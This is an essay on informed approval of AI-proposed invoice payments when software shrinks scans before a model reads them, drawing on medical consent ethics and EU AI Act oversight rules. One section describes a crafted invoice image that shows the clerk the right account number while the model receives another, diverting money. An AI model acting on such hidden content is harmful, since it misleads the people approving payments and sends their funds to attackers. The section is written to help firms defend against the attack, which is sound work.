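Beauchamp and Faden also separate two meanings of informed consent that people often confuse. In the first, a person intentionally authorises something with substantial understanding and substantial freedom from others' control. In the second, an approval counts if it followed an institution's rules, whatever those are. The clerk's click can easily meet the second standard, since she had the authority to approve and pressed the right button, but it may still fail the first, which is more demanding. A firm that cites the click as proof of informed approval treats the two as the same.

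Consent requires people to agree to something, not just to be told about it. In a 1982 survey that Beauchamp and Faden cite, only 26 per cent of American physicians connected informed consent with a patient permitting or agreeing to treatment. Most seemed to think it meant explaining things to the patient. A software company could make a similar mistake by treating a paragraph in its documentation as the user's agreement.

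### When the difference is material

Nobody can tell an approver everything about how software handles an image, so there has to be a test for which facts matter. English and Scottish law has one for medical risks, from the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9 to 10 per cent risk that her baby's shoulders would be too wide to pass through her pelvis. Her doctor didn't mention this because she thought the risk of grave harm to the baby was very small and that women who heard about it would choose a caesarean. The baby was born with serious disabilities, and the court found unanimously for Montgomery.

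Under the court's test, a risk is material if a reasonable patient in the same situation would probably think it important, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The court added that percentages can't settle whether a risk is material. They also can't settle whether an image has lost something important. Older Claude models receive 14 per cent of the pixels in the clerk's scan, but a page in large type could lose that many and still be readable, while a page that kept half its pixels could lose a decimal point.

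The court also corrected the lower courts on causation. They had considered how Montgomery would have reacted to the tiny risk of grave injury, when they should have asked how she would have reacted to the much larger risk of the obstructed birth itself. An auditor can make the same mistake by asking the clerk whether she would have minded the software resizing her scan, which she probably wouldn't have. It is more useful to ask whether she would have approved €4,800 if she had known that the assistant couldn't read the footnote.

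After an approval, a mismatch is material if knowing about it would have changed the decision. A designer can't apply that test in advance, because next month's invoices don't exist yet. The designer needs a test closer to the court's, based on what a reasonable approver would want to know.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes two alternatives to this reasonable-person standard. Under a professional standard, people need to be told only what members of the profession usually mention, so if no software company warned users about resizing, none would have to. Under an individual standard, each person must be told what they in particular would find relevant. For example, a clerk who knows that Brandt Papier always puts deposits in its footnotes has more reason than most to care whether the assistant can read them. A software company can't know such details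 about every user, so the reasonable-person standard is the practical one for a general warning.

### Does the approver need to know about the resizing?

On one view, how the software prepared the image is a technicality, because the clerk approved the outcome knowing that €4,800 would go to Brandt Papier. The best support for this view comes from Millum and Bromwich (2018), *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, although they write about consent in general. They argue that a person needs to understand only three things: that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is being asked to consent to.

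The last of these doesn't require a full description. A patient who lets a doctor draw blood has to understand that a needle will go into his arm, but not its speed and direction. A wrong mental picture needn't matter either. If Freya texts Massimo that she is waiting outside in her car, and he imagines a red Corvette, he has understood the message even if the car is a white Mini. Resizing can seem like a detail of the same kind. If the clerk has to know about it, it is hard to see why she shouldn't also have to know about compression, colour conversion and visual tokens. The screen could then have so many notices that she reads none of them.

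The opposing view holds that approval based on a false belief about what the model read authorises only what the approver understood. An example in Dougherty (2020), *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, supports this view. A physician doesn't tell a patient that removing his prostate will make him sterile. The patient, who is unwilling to become sterile, signs the form. His consent is invalid even though he knows which operation he is having.

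Dougherty explains this with the principle that someone who fails in a duty to help another person decide can't use that person's choice to justify their own actions if the failure explains the choice. Dougherty intends the argument to apply outside medicine, and the principle covers interference with property as well as with bodies. Under this principle, a vendor that knows its product makes the invoice's small print illegible to the model, and doesn't tell the clerk, can't use her click to justify the overpayment.

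The vendor could reply that the footnote was on the clerk's screen and she could have read it. Dougherty accepts that people can be responsible for their own ignorance. If she had ignored a clear warning from the product, her approval would stand. But she skipped the footnote because she thought the assistant had read it, and the product gave her no reason to think otherwise. Her employer can fairly say that she should have checked, but the vendor is in a weaker position to say so because it sold the firm an assistant to do the reading.

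The two sides disagree mostly about what she approved. The outcome view is right if she approved "pay €4,800", but if she approved "pay the amount due on this invoice", the assistant did something she hadn't approved. Millum and Bromwich's own theory supports the second reading. They hold that context determines what people communicate in a conversation, so a doctor who asks to "insert a needle" before a biopsy means a medical needle without having to say so. When a screen shows a proposed payment beside an invoice, most people would take it to be the amount due on the invoice.

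Millum and Bromwich also discuss a harder case, in which a patient agrees to a biopsy while imagining an ordinary hypodermic needle, but the doctor uses a much wider one that he would have refused. The doctor had offered to show him the equipment, and the consent form described the needle accurately. When software silently downscales an image, the clerk gets neither a description of the smaller image nor an offer to see it.

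The false-belief view is right about the lost deposit, but it goes too far if it cancels the whole approval. The clerk meant to pay Brandt Papier, and €3,600 of the money was owed. *The Scope of Consent* argues that what an act of consent permits is distinct from what the person had in mind. The bank can rely on her approval even if the vendor can't, because it saw a valid instruction with the right amount and payee and had no way to know about a footnote.

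How much the approver needs to know depends partly on the stakes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a demanding form of consent tends to be more necessary when an intervention is risky or has a large impact. Nurses, for example, don't give long explanations before routine blood tests. A firm could reasonably skip the warning that the model receives a smaller image when the bill is €30 for stationery, but require it when the bill is €4,800.

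A person should need much less information to refuse than to approve. Dougherty argues that a refusal can count even when the person knows too little to give valid consent. The Deny button should therefore always work immediately, even if the clerk hasn't opened the page or given a reason.

### Developers are told, but approvers may not be

Anthropic tells developers to review Claude's readings of images carefully, especially when the stakes are high, and not to use Claude for sensitive image analysis without human oversight. OpenAI lists small text among its models' limitations, recommends enlarging it, and tells developers to account for such limitations in designing their applications. The advice is sensible, but an accounts clerk has no reason to read the guides that contain it.

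Human oversight works only if the person can catch the model's mistakes. A clerk who doesn't know that the assistant struggles with small print will probably spend her time checking the total, which the assistant reads well. The developers know where mistakes are likely, but they don't review the invoices.

Information about the resizing has to pass from the model company to the product team, then to the firm that buys the product, and finally to the clerk, and it can be lost at any step. Asking the assistant is a poor substitute. Anthropic says Claude doesn't receive an image's metadata, and OpenAI says its models don't process it, so neither company's models can look up the scan's original dimensions in the file. Unless the product's software has given the assistant both sizes, it may have no basis for telling the clerk whether it received the full-size page.

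Making the facts public, so that anyone who is worried can find them, may be enough for an auditor, but it doesn't protect the clerk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument for a similar approach in medicine, that people need ready access to information in case they suspect abuse, rather than full disclosure beforehand. But the clerk sees a sharp invoice on her screen, so she has no reason to be suspicious.

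### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the uses in Annex III, which covers stand-alone systems. The requirement probably doesn't apply to the clerk's assistant, because paying a supplier doesn't resemble any of these uses, but it probably does apply to an assistant that reads loan applicants' scanned bank statements to help a lender assess their credit.

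These duties haven't started yet. An amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, the date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Omnibus left the Act's general application date unchanged, except for provisions with dates of their own.

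Article 13, in the version adopted in 2024, requires instructions for the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system. These must cover the system's limitations, the known circumstances that can affect its accuracy and, where appropriate, the input data it needs. A lender could reasonably expect them to mention that the model may not be able to read small print on a full-page scan. But the instructions go to the lender, and they don't help the loan officer if they stay on the IT department's server.

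The European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 14*, requires the system to enable the people who oversee it to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. A loan officer who sees a sharp bank statement and doesn't know that the model received a blurred one lacks this understanding, so she has no reason to use the override. On a plain reading, a material mismatch in a high-risk system that the overseer isn't told about would be hard to reconcile with this article.

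A vendor could answer that the article requires these things only "as appropriate and proportionate", and that general training on the system's weaknesses is enough. That is a poor defence when the resize happens to every page and software could report it in one line, though it might be a fair one for a rare defect.

Article 14 also requires that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for this bias between providers and deployers. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, which for a lending product is usually the product's maker and not the model company. A general warning about over-reliance wouldn't fix a mismatch between the images, because the loan officer could be properly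 sceptical of the model's judgement and still assume that it had received the same page.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes. This definition applies when an organisation relies on a person's consent to process their personal data. The clerk's click isn't consent of this kind, because she is approving a payment for her employer. Even if the supplier is a sole trader whose name and address are personal data, the firm would normally process them to perform a contract or meet a legal obligation.

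The definition could matter in a consumer app that asks people to agree before a model reads their photographs. Suppose someone uploads a picture of a receipt, and a medical letter beside it is legible at full size but not in the small preview. If the model receives the full-size picture, it is doubtful whether that person's consent to processing the letter was specific or informed. Usually, though, shrinking gives the model less personal data than the person agreed to share.

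Neither Article 14 nor the GDPR's definition of consent mentions image size, and *Montgomery* was about childbirth. Applying the first two to a shrunken page is a matter of interpretation, and applying *Montgomery* is only an analogy. For more detail on Article 14, a firm could consult the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency.

### An illegible footnote

Suppose the clerk's scan reaches an older Claude model at 924 × 1307 pixels, and the footnote is printed too faintly for anyone to read at that size. The assistant proposes €4,800 and the clerk approves.

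Her approval was not informed. She knew the amount and the payee, but she believed the amount was based on the whole page. The mismatch was material, because she would have paid €3,600 if she had known the assistant couldn't read the footnote and had checked the footnote herself.

The product team could have prevented the error most easily, by sending the model a larger copy, showing the clerk the same copy the model received, or warning her that the two differed. The model company has a reasonable defence because it published its size rule and offers a setting that rejects oversized images. The firm could have tested the product with one of its own invoices before it let the assistant propose payments. The clerk could have read the footnote, and her employer may hold her partly responsible, but she had the least information of anyone involved.

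The payment log looks the same whether the resize made the deposit footnote unreadable or the assistant overlooked it, so the most important record is the exact image sent to the model. If people who haven't seen the invoice can't read the deposit in that image, after any further resizing by the model company, the resize removed information that the approval screen showed. If they can read it easily, the assistant probably overlooked the footnote, and the resize isn't to blame.

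### Text that only the model received

Another invoice contains an image crafted so that the clerk sees Brandt Papier's usual account number while the model receives a different one. The approval screen shows only the payee's name and the amount, both correct. She approves the payment, and the money goes to a stranger.

This approval was less informed than the last one. The clerk didn't know which account she was paying, and she couldn't have found out even by reading every word on her screen. Whoever made the image can't rely on her approval, because they obtained it by deceit.

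The vendor's position is less clear. Dougherty limits the duty to disclose to what a person can reasonably be expected to know. He compares a researcher who gives a patient a radium enema in 1900, not knowing that radium is dangerous, with one who does the same in 2000 and knows it is. A vendor can't know that a particular invoice is crafted, but since Trail of Bits published its demonstrations in August 2025, a vendor that builds payment software can be expected to know that such images exist. This vendor could have shown the full account number and checked it against the supplier register, which would have stopped the payment without anyone detecting the image. The firm could have insisted on that check too, but the clerk could have done almost nothing.

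If the model company shrank the image, the firm can only approximate the copy that the model received, so a rebuilt copy that shows nothing suspicious doesn't clear the supplier. The tool call is better evidence. If it contains an account number that isn't in the displayed image, the register or any other material the model received, either the model made the number up or it came from something the clerk couldn't see. The firm should keep the original file and the email it came with, because a screenshot or converted copy may not preserve the hidden content.

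### A mismatch without effect

On a third invoice, the illegible footnote gives only the supplier's company registration number. The assistant proposes the correct amount and the clerk approves it.

Her approval was informed enough for this payment. She was wrong about what the assistant had read, but the missing text didn't affect what the firm owed. Bromwich and Millum (2013) hold that consent can be valid even when a person doesn't understand everything that should have been disclosed, and her approval is a fairly clear example.

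The vendor still bears some blame. Dougherty points out that someone who withholds information that turns out to be irrelevant has still been negligent, because they took the risk that it would matter. The product handled this invoice exactly as it handled the one with the deposit, and the outcomes differed only because of the footnote's wording. An auditor should therefore report the mismatch as a product fault, even though there is no payment to correct.

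A correct amount doesn't show that a mismatch had no effect, because the assistant might have missed a deposit in the footnote and found it in an earlier email. The auditor needs the source image to read the missing text, and the rest of the request to see where else the assistant could have found that information.

### Records and who keeps them

| Question in a dispute | Record that helps to answer it | What the record can't prove |
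|---|---|---|
| What did the model receive? | The image bytes in the request, with the model, settings and date | The exact pixels, if the model company resized the image later |
| What could the clerk see? | The displayed image, window size and zoom, and whether she opened the full page | That she read it |
| What had anyone told her? | The wording of any notice on that version of the screen, and her training record | That she understood it |
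| What did she authorise? | The tool call as displayed and as sent | That she would have approved it with better information |
| Did the missing text matter? | The source image, the purchase order and the supplier's statement of account | What she would have done |

The last column matters because records can show what each party had in front of it, but not what the clerk believed. To learn that, the auditor has to ask her, preferably soon, and compare her answer with what she normally does. If she has deducted every other deposit she noticed, she would very likely have deducted this one had she noticed it.

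The vendor usually has the request and the image in it, while the firm has the source image, the purchase order and the supplier's statement. Their contract should set how long each keeps its records, with an upper limit because invoices can contain personal data. If the vendor deletes request images after 30 days and Brandt Papier sends its statements every quarter, the image may be gone before anyone notices that the firm overpaid by €1,200.
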